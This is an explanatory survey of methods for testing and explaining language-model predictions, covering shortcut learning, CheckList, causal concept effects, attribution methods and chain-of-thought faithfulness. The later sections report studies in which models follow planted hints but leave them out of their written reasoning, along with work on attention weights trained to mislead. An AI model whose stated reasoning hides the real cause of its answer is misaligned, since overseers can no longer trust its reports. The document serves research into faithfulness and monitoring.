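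All four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI came close to the first pattern. BERT, then a state-of-the-art model from Google, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People also found the sentences somewhat difficult, with crowdworkers averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty can't explain the models' lopsided errors. McCoy and colleagues had also chosen verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the test needs, so unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely cause.

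The result also holds outside the 2019 training runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training averages 84.6% accuracy on MNLI but about 10% on the overlap pairs where the shortcut fails.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set brought most models to high scores on HANS, but this is weak evidence that they had learned to reason about the sentences. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled some of them and failed on others. It scored 0% on passive sentences that imply the second sentence in the pair, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added data, where no passive sentence implied the second. Researchers who train a model on a challenge set therefore need a different one to test it.

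A model's training data may also have included the test items. *MorphNLI* (2025) notes that the GPT models are known to have seen MNLI's development set, on which researchers often report results. This makes recent high scores hard to interpret. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns or all the verbs from test sentences and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage without nouns and 71% without verbs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% and 64%, and Mistral Large 3 kept 36% and 50%.

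These models evidently don't need the whole sentence to get many answers right. They may use a shortcut such as the presence of "not", recall the original item, or make a sensible guess from what is left. Testing people on the same damaged sentences, and models on newly written ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

The scoring method also affects the measured loss of accuracy. With the nouns removed from the text, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MNLI items, up from 38%. Correcting for this preference reduced the loss from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from the model giving one answer more often.

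### CheckList's three types of test

BLiMP and HANS each examine one kind of ability in depth, but a developer usually needs broader coverage. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts the software engineering practice of checking a program's outputs without looking at its code. Its method, CheckList, is a grid whose rows are abilities, such as negation, vocabulary and robustness to typos, and whose columns are three types of test. The table gives an example of each type, with failure rates for the sentiment analysis service that Google sold in 2019. The table's last column adapts the tests to the Sydney example.

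| Type of test | Prediction | Example in sentiment analysis | Failure rate | Version for capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The model gets very simple cases right | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | 54.2% | "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the output the same | Another place name in a tweet to an airline doesn't change the sentiment | 20.8% | "Australia's capital city is" gives the same answer as "The capital of Australia is" |
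| Directional expectation | A relevant change moves the output the right way | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make a tweet more positive | 34.6% | "Largest city" in place of "capital" raises the score of Sydney relative to Canberra |

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so an analyst can run them on any collection of real text without knowing the correct answers. The tests do need a tolerance for small changes in output. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

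Such tests reveal faults that an average score hides. In a standard test set of film-review sentences, BERT was 91.5% accurate on those containing a negation. But it failed 84.8% of simple cases where the negation comes last, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

A grid of abilities also helps people think of tests. In a two-hour study, 18 NLP practitioners tested a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 faults worth investigating. Those given a list of abilities averaged 5.5, and those also given templates averaged 6.2. Each group had only six people, who rated the severity of the faults they found, though another person's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

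Passing a test is less informative than failing it. For example, the commercial services correctly rated "I am a black woman" and similar sentences as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that these services are not unfair enough to fail a very simple test.

### Measuring the effect of a concept

The tests so far count passes and failures. To measure how strongly a model responds to something, an analyst can estimate a causal concept effect: the average change in output when one concept in the text changes and the rest stays the same. A concept here is a property such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, which a writer can express in many ways. If *f* is the model's output and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the texts, the effect of changing concept *C* from *c* to *c*′ is

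effect = (1/*n*) Σ [ *f*(*x*ᵢ with *C* = *c*′) − *f*(*x*ᵢ with *C* = *c*) ]

The formula requires two versions of the same review, one that praises the food and one that criticises it. Comparing different existing reviews would mix the effect of the food with the effect of the service, because restaurants with good food often have good service too.

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had crowdworkers write these versions. Starting from 2,299 restaurant reviews, workers changed what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and tried to leave everything else alone. This gave 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of every text, and five gave the whole text a rating from one to five stars. Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT to predict the stars and compared the effects of changing each aspect from negative to positive:

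| Aspect | Change in BERT's rating (stars) | Change in people's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues describe BERT's responses and people's as well aligned, and the order is the same for both. But BERT responds to service about 45% more strongly than people do, a difference that the ranking alone doesn't show.

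CEBaB was designed mainly to test explanation methods. Each method predicts how a model's output would change if, say, the service described in a review had been better, and CEBaB compares that prediction with the actual change when the review is edited that way. Most methods did no better than a simple baseline, which takes a different review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for that one.

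Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that human edits only approximate the text that would have existed if the concept had been different, so they build the whole process that produces the text. They specify which concepts influence which others, draw values for them, and have GPT-4o write a text that expresses those values in a set narrative structure. To change a concept, they give it a new value, update every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with all other settings the same. The three datasets cover job applications, symptom reports and interviews with nurses about violence at work.

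In the job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change those too. The result is the total effect of gender, including its effects through other concepts, while CEBaB tries to isolate the direct effect. An analyst who suspects a hiring model of discrimination needs to decide which effect matters.

In earlier work on CEBaB, having a language model edit the text gave better explanations than finding a similar existing text, but in LIBERTy the opposite was true. Toker and colleagues suggest that the model's edits scored well on CEBaB because they resemble the human edits used as the reference.

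They also report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 respond only weakly to race, gender and age, and they suspect that developers trained the models to ignore these. This explanation fits the job applications, where GPT-4o reacted less to all three than any of the models trained on the data. It fits the nurse interviews less well, because GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race there than the other four models did. GPT-4o also wrote the texts, so its results may not carry over to human writing or to newer models.

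All these estimates assume that an edit changes only the property it targets. In CEBaB, 99% of edits with a clear majority label achieved the intended change, but many replaced most of the review's text, so tone or detail may also have changed. *RATE* (2024) measures how reward models, which score answers during training, respond to properties of those answers. It found that rewriting with a language model also shifts properties other than the target, such as grammar and tone. Checking that the target has changed doesn't reveal these shifts.

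Even a perfect editor would leave another problem. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that "the effect of the patient's gender" on a medical answer is not well defined, because a prompt can express gender in many ways and the model may react differently to each. It takes three remedies from causal inference: specifying the exact wording, showing that the effect is stable across wordings, or defining an average over a stated set of them. For the capital prompts, the second remedy would mean repeating the whole test with "seat of government" and "Which city is the capital?". If the gap were 27 points with one wording and 5 with another, the original result would be largely due to the prompt's wording.

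## Explaining one prediction by its input

A test across 200 places can show how often a model names the largest city instead of the capital, but not which words of the prompt led to a particular answer of "Sydney". To find out, an analyst usually gives each part of the input an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Software often displays these scores by highlighting the most important words. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) ranks highlights among the least abstract explanations because they can refer only to tokens in the text. Highlighting "Australia", for example, can't express the general idea that the model confuses famous cities with capitals.

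### Choosing the output, the contrast and the units

Before computing any scores, the analyst chooses the output to explain, an alternative to compare it with, and the units to score, which may be tokens, longer spans or whole sentences. Tokens suit a five-word prompt, while sentences are easier to read in a long document and take less compute to test because there are fewer of them. After computing the scores, the analyst tests them by changing the input again.

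For the invented Sydney model, the output is "Sydney", the alternative is "Canberra" and the units are words. The table shows what happens when the analyst masks a word (replaces it with a neutral placeholder). The numbers are again made up.

| Prompt | Probability of Sydney | Probability of Canberra | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| "capital" masked | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.90 |
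| "Australia" masked | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.10 |

A word's contribution is the original difference minus the difference without that word:

"capital": 0.61 − 1.90 = −1.29

"Australia": 0.61 − 0.10 = +0.51

The negative score means that "capital" pushes the model towards the correct answer, Canberra, but not strongly enough to change its output.

The word "capital" makes both cities more likely, but it raises Canberra's probability tenfold and Sydney's less than threefold. Without the contrast, the analyst would have seen only that masking the word lowers Sydney's probability from 0.55 to 0.20, and would have reached the opposite conclusion, that "capital" supports Sydney. Masking "Australia" removes nearly all of Sydney's probability but has almost the same effect on Canberra's, so the word explains why the model names an Australian city much better than it explains why the model prefers Sydney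 to Canberra.

### Computing the scores

The calculation above is called leave-one-out. If *f*(*x*) is the chosen output for input *x*, the score of word *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with word *i* masked).

Leave-one-out needs only the model's outputs, and anyone can check a score by repeating the experiment. The method takes one extra run per word, so long texts take a lot of compute. It can also miss redundant words. If a prompt mentions Australia twice, masking either mention alone may change nothing, and both would then score zero.

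Gradient times input is much cheaper. The gradient measures how *f* responds to a tiny change in the word's embedding *e*ᵢ. Multiplying the two estimates the effect of removing the whole embedding:

*φ*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*e*ᵢ

One forward and one backward pass through the network score every word. But the estimate is accurate only if *f* changes at a steady rate. Suppose *f* rises as the embedding grows from zero to half its full size, then levels off. At full size the gradient is zero, so the word scores zero even though removing it would undo the entire rise.

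Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *e*′, such as a row of padding tokens, to the real one:

*φ*ᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *e*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*e*ᵢ at *e*′ + *α*(*e* − *e*′) d*α*

In the example, the average includes the half of the path where *f* was rising, so the word gets full credit. The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, most of which are blends of embeddings that correspond to no actual text. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline.

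Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with words that interact. They average a word's contribution over every possible set *S* of the other words:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of words, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present. The weights give the same result as adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each word changes the output.

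Suppose only "capital" and "Australia" can be masked, and the logit difference is 0.31 with both masked. Restoring "capital" first changes the difference by −0.21, and restoring "Australia" then adds 0.51. In the other order, "Australia" adds 1.59 and "capital" then changes the difference by −1.29. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are −0.75 for "capital" and +1.05 for "Australia". They sum to 0.30, which is the gap in logit difference between the full prompt and the one with both words masked. The leave-one-out scores sum to −0.78 because they measure each word's effect only when the other word is present.

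Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of words, which for 30 words means more than a billion runs. LIME and SHAP work from a sample instead. LIME masks random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

*f* ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

The value of *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is masked, and *w*ᵢ becomes the word's score. Texts closer to the original get more weight in the fit. The most common version of SHAP fits the same formula but weights the texts so that the scores would equal the Shapley values if the sample included every combination. Both methods work without access to the model's internals. Their scores can vary from one random sample to the next, and a linear formula can't show that two words matter only in combination.

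### The smallest edit that changes the answer

An analyst can also look for the smallest edit that changes the answer, instead of scoring every word. Suppose the invented model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", but completes "The federal capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". The explanation is that the model produced "Sydney" because the prompt didn't include the word "federal". A user can understand this without knowing what a logit is, and can check it by running the new prompt.

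The analyst still needs to specify a contrasting answer. Replacing "Australia" with "France" also changes the answer, but only because it changes the question. The analyst should therefore search for edits that change the answer to "Canberra".

Madsen and colleagues describe two programs that automate the search for counterfactual edits, MiCE and Polyjuice, which both use a second model to write the edits. Madsen and colleagues distinguish these edits from adversarial examples, which are meant to make the model answer wrongly. A counterfactual edit should change the text so that the new answer is appropriate.

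Edits proposed by a second model avoid the gaps that masking leaves, but several equally small edits may change the answer. Adding "federal" and replacing "capital" with "government seat" could each change it while suggesting different causes. Showing only one would make the explanation look more definite than it is. The second model may also never propose the most informative edit.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

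Researchers often test a set of highlighted words, called a rationale, by removing it and then by keeping nothing else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed this pair of tests for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. If *m* is the model's probability for its original answer and *r* is the rationale,

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

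sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the model's confidence in its answer, and a sufficiency value near zero, because the rationale alone produces nearly the same confidence as the full input.

When "Australia" is the rationale for "Sydney", masking it lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.021. Comprehensiveness is therefore about 0.53, which means the prediction depends heavily on the word. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.15 with only "Australia" left, sufficiency is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40, which is poor because the word alone is not enough to produce the answer.

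DeYoung and colleagues measure agreement with the human annotations separately, as a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also favour some methods because of how they are defined. For a one-word rationale, comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out score, so no method can choose a higher-scoring word than leave-one-out does.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

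Deleting "capital" leaves "The of Australia is", a string the model has probably never seen. The output may change only because the input is unusual, the same problem that arises when activations are set to zero. This objection applies to the ERASER tests as well as to leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP.

Placeholders don't fully solve the problem. BERT's training included a special mask token that marked missing words, but most current language models have no such token. Researchers have used padding and end-of-text markers instead, but these may have their own effects on a model's output.

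A better reply is to compare the deletion with random deletions of the same size. If removing the highlighted words has a much larger effect, damage alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since both texts are damaged. However, deleting a noun may damage a sentence more than deleting "the", even when the prediction doesn't depend on the noun's meaning. Analysts can also replace the highlighted words with other ordinary words. The score then measures the effect of having "capital" rather than substitutes such as "largest city" or "oldest port", and the analyst has to justify the list of substitutes.

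*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* mentions tests that perturb token representations instead of deleting tokens, which makes the input less unnatural. Retraining the model on texts with deleted tokens would make such inputs normal for it, but the analyst would then be testing a different model.

Replacing "capital" with a placeholder raises the logit difference to 1.90, and this is true however odd the input is. The objection casts doubt on the further conclusion that the model uses "capital" in this way on normal text.

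### Attention as an explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the use of attention weights as attributions. The weights are convenient for this purpose because they are positive, sum to one and need no extra computation. In recurrent text classifiers, however, Jain and Wallace often found only a weak correlation between attention weights and scores from gradients or leave-one-out. They could also find very different weights for the same input that left the prediction almost unchanged, so the original weights couldn't be the only explanation of the prediction.

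Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so weights that an analyst invents for a single input may not correspond to any model that training could produce. They argued for the stricter test of training whole models to use different attention. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't prove the first one false. On some of the datasets, a model with fixed, equal weights did about as well, so attention weights could explain little about the predictions there.

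Part of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Attention weights can be part of the computation without being the only cause of the answer. Madsen and colleagues note that later papers also reached contradictory conclusions. DeYoung and colleagues argue that attention weights do not generally give faithful explanations, and cite work showing that developers can train a model to have misleading attention weights.

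Deceptive explanations can have serious consequences. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites studies of reoffending, college admission and credit predictions in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

### Disagreement and impossibility results

Different methods often rank the words of the same input differently, even when none of them is wrong. For "Australia", leave-one-out gave +0.51 and the Shapley calculation gave +1.05, and each figure is correct for the quantity it measures. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreements to choices such as the baseline and how a method alters the input. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions.

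Testing doesn't settle the disagreements either. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers who evaluate faithfulness typically use only one measure, and that results from different studies are often incompatible.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more fundamental limit on methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. If a user of such a method tries to infer from a feature's score how the model responds to changes in that feature near the current input, they may do no better than guessing.

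Suppose a model has a single numerical input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 0.5 at the actual input of 1. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the difference between these outputs, which is 0.5. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 0.5, while another's might rise to 0.8 and then fall back to 0.5. Both inputs would get the same score, even though increasing the input slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

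The theorem assumes that the model could be any function from a rich class, a condition neural networks meet, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. The result is worst-case, so it doesn't prove that the scores mislead on a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

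These experiments didn't include text, and analysts of text rarely want to know about tiny changes to an embedding. But the same mistake is easy to make with words. A score of +1.05 for "Australia" measures the word's effect relative to a placeholder, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the user wrote "the Commonwealth of Australia" instead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it, but testing a single rewording takes only one run.

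*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The instability arises because several models can fit the data while relying on different features from a correlated group.

### Long prompts

Prompts may contain several documents, and users want to know which one the answer came from. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses constructed cases where the right explanation is known. For example, a model recalls that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but a passage in the prompt places it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage.

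They tested four methods on five open models with up to 7 billion parameters, and measured how well the five highest scores indicated whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, leave-one-out typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the answer's source. Integrated gradients and the attention weights of a head in the last layer removed only about 9%, even though both had scored well on standard faithfulness tests. Good results on deletion tests evidently don't guarantee that highlights show where an answer came from.

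The fourth method, MechLight, was the best overall. It finds the attention head that contributes most to the logit difference between the two candidate answers, then uses that head's attention weights as scores. When there were two competing passages, MechLight still removed only about 25% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, while leave-one-out removed 18%. Attention weights can therefore be informative if the analyst first identifies a head that matters for the answer.

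All four methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer. They also gave higher scores to passages in certain positions, whatever the content. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to score the later of two passages higher, while the attention-based methods scored the earlier one higher. An analyst can check for this bias by swapping the passages and recomputing the scores.

### Answers of many tokens

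Sun and colleagues explained only the first token of each answer, and they suspect this added noise for longer answers. The problem is greater for models that write out their reasoning. If a model writes "Australia's main city is Sydney, so the answer is Sydney", the final word may depend mostly on the earlier "Sydney", which the model wrote itself. Attributing the final word directly to the prompt would then miss most of the influence on it.

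*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores the influence of every earlier token on each generated token, then traces that influence back to the prompt. If the earlier "Sydney" accounts for 0.8 of the final "Sydney" score, and "Australia" in the prompt accounts for 0.9 of the earlier "Sydney" score, then "Australia" receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 by this route. The total for "Australia" is the sum over all routes from it to the final "Sydney".

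*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the whole response at once. It keeps the response fixed and measures *F*, the response's log probability given the prompt, which is a sum over tokens as in the BLiMP tests. It then masks all the prompt tokens under study and measures *F* again. To divide the change among those tokens, it works backwards through the network. For an operation that turns *a* into *h*, it uses the slope between the two runs, (*h*₁ − *h*₀) / (*a*₁ − *a*₀), instead of the slope at one point, which ordinary gradients use. When two quantities are multiplied together and both change, as attention weights and the vectors they multiply do, it splits their joint effect equally. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured change in *F*, so an analyst can sum them over a sentence or a passage.

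Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples, using the open model Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.23 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.35 for FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses. But it did worse than FlashTrace when the model had to look up eight keys at once, scoring 0.43 compared with 0.35.

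The deletion test resembles what DeltaTrace calculates, so it isn't a fully independent test. A stronger test used six tasks with a known piece of evidence hidden among distractors, and DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of that evidence than FlashTrace. But DeltaTrace's scores apply only to the response the model wrote. The model might have reasoned differently with part of the prompt missing, and scoring a fixed response can't show how.

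### Words, pairs and spans

Scores for single words can hide relations between parts of the input. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the claim contains "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence contains "Los Angeles County". Word scores might highlight "USA" and "California" without showing what connects them. A token-pair explanation scores the link between a word in the claim and a word in the evidence. A span explanation scores the link between whole phrases by averaging the scores of their token pairs.

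The thesis compares all three forms on two tasks, natural language inference and fact checking. It uses two models, BERT and BART, and three ways of computing the scores, which gives 12 comparisons. Span explanations contain more words, so the tests mask or keep the same number of tokens for each form.

Single words scored highest on comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons, and token pairs did in the other five. Spans never came first, probably because a readable phrase includes words that the prediction doesn't depend on. But spans scored highest on sufficiency in seven comparisons, and both spans and pairs agreed with human annotations more than single words did. In nine comparisons, spans were also the most useful for training a second model to predict the first one's answers, improving its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points.

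These advantages are not uniform, since pairs and spans did not reliably beat randomly chosen words on sufficiency for the longer fact-checking inputs. BERT and BART are also much smaller than current language models, and the thesis left out larger decoder-only models because of the computing power they required. Spans look like the better choice for a reader comparing a claim with its evidence, while single words are a better starting point for a developer who wants to know which words a prediction depends on.

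## Explaining one prediction in the model's own words

Unlike word scores, a written explanation can express a general idea, and a language model will produce one on request. For the invented model that answers "Sydney", this text could take three forms, each of which is evidence of something different:

- A reason given after the answer, such as "I chose Sydney because it is Australia's best-known city." This can't have influenced the answer, but it may help a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions.
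- Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought: "Australia's largest city is Sydney, so the capital is Sydney." Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can affect the answer. Altering it shows whether it did.
- A report on the model's computation, such as "Removing the word 'Australia' would change the answer to London." An experiment on the model can show whether the report is true.

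Some providers of commercial models show users a summary instead of the original chain of thought, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A summary can leave out hesitation and self-correction, which a reader would need to see to judge how confident the model was.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness is to plant a cause in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

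Young's version has four steps:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

For the Sydney prompt, the hint could be "A geography professor believes the answer is Melbourne." Suppose the model switches to Melbourne and explains that the federal government once sat there. This is true, so the explanation is plausible, but the professor's opinion caused the switch.

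Suppose an analyst repeats the test for 200 places, each time suggesting a wrong city that the model didn't choose at first. The counts are made up.

| Answer after the hint | Cases | Explanation mentions the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 132 | 96 |
| Changed to the suggested city | 60 | 24 |
| Changed to another city | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 124 |

The hint changed the answer to the suggested city in 60 cases, and the explanation mentioned the hint in 24 of them, a rate of 40%. Counting mentions in all 200 cases would give 62%, but most of those mentions come from cases where the model kept its answer and may have brought up the professor only to disagree.

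Dividing 24 by 200 would also be wrong, because it would count cases with no influence to disclose as failures and so penalise models for resisting hints. Suppose a second model followed the hint only 10 times and acknowledged it in 8 of those cases. It would score 4%, compared with 12% for the first model, even though it acknowledged the hint in 80% of the cases where it followed it.

Some answers may change by chance, so the analyst should also repeat the questions without any hint and count how often the answers change.

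Young reports that Chen and colleagues ran the test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When the hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those 10,276 cases (69.7%). This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. It was 79.4% when the hint was an answer key obtained without authorisation, but only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

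DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the score was higher because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. The definition alone can make a large difference. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. A second procedure searched the same cases for key phrases, sent only the unclear ones to a panel of three models, and gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

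The two methods disagreed most about hints that cited an expert, with rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. A phrase search would count "The professor suggests Melbourne, but let me check" as acknowledging the hint even if the model then gave other reasons for choosing Melbourne. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows that the choice of method also changes how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. Rates from studies that judge acknowledgement differently are therefore not comparable.

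A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less about the hint's role than one who also sees the reasoning. In a simple keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. He interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one answer, so there was little reason to mention the hint in the final text.

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because they only work on models that hints can mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If a model never follows the hint, there are no cases from which to compute a rate.

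Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is Sydney larger than Melbourne?" and "Is Melbourne larger than Sydney?", citing population in one case and area in the other. Reasoning models produced less unfaithful reasoning than other models, but still produced some.

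### Changing the written reasoning

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affects the answer by cutting or altering it. Suppose the invented model writes, "Australia's largest city is Sydney. A capital is usually the largest city. So the capital is Sydney." An analyst could delete all three sentences and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still answers "Sydney", it didn't need the text. The analyst could also change the first sentence to "Australia's largest city is Perth" and let the model continue. If it then answers "Perth", the text influenced the answer.

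In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on an assistant with 175 billion parameters, sampling 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The table shows four of the tasks. The dependence scores are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

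| Task | Dependence when cut | Dependence with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Removing all of the reasoning changed over 60% of the answers on AQuA but less than 10% on ARC Easy. A model can also depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it. On LogiQA, the reasoning had the second-largest effect on the answers but barely improved accuracy.

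Two further tests examined why reasoning helps when it does. Replacing the text with rows of dots gave the model as many tokens to compute with, but accuracy did not rise. Rewording the text left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model was probably not storing useful information in its choice of words. These chains of thought averaged only four sentences. The reasoning models in Young's study typically wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the results may not apply to them.

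An unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the text. The network may have followed the same steps internally, in which case the text would be accurate but redundant. Conversely, a model can depend fully on its written reasoning and still leave out an important cause. The professor's hint could lead it to write about Melbourne's history, which could then lead it to answer "Melbourne". Deleting the text would change the answer, so the model would pass this test, but it would fail the hint test.

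On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could already answer many questions without written reasoning. Their addition experiments support this, since answers depended less on the reasoning when the sums were easier. How hard a task is for a given model therefore seems to matter more than the model's size alone.

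*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. Lanham and colleagues accept a similar limit, since each of their tests could rule out only one way a model's stated reasoning might be unfaithful.

### Predicting other answers

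Researchers also judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If the invented model's explanation for answering "Sydney" is that the capital is the largest city, a reader should expect "Toronto" for Canada and "Istanbul" for Turkey. If the model answers "Ottawa" and "Ankara", the explanation was misleading, even though these answers are correct.

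*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes two measures of an explanation. Precision is the share of readers' predictions about the model's answers that are correct, and generality is the variety of questions for which the explanation lets readers make a prediction. Both are needed, because an explanation that applies only to Australia could be perfectly precise and almost useless. The paper reports no correlation between simulatability and plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

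A reader might predict many answers correctly without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have other language models predict each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 60 of 100 capitals right without the explanation and 74 with it, the gain is 0.14 / 0.40, or 35%.

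Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions were based on profiles from existing datasets, such as medical records and census data, and the two profiles in a pair differed in at most two attributes. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, by 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for diabetes diagnosis but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

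Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models don't always answer the same way. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, while explanations achieved 35.6%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the shortfall.

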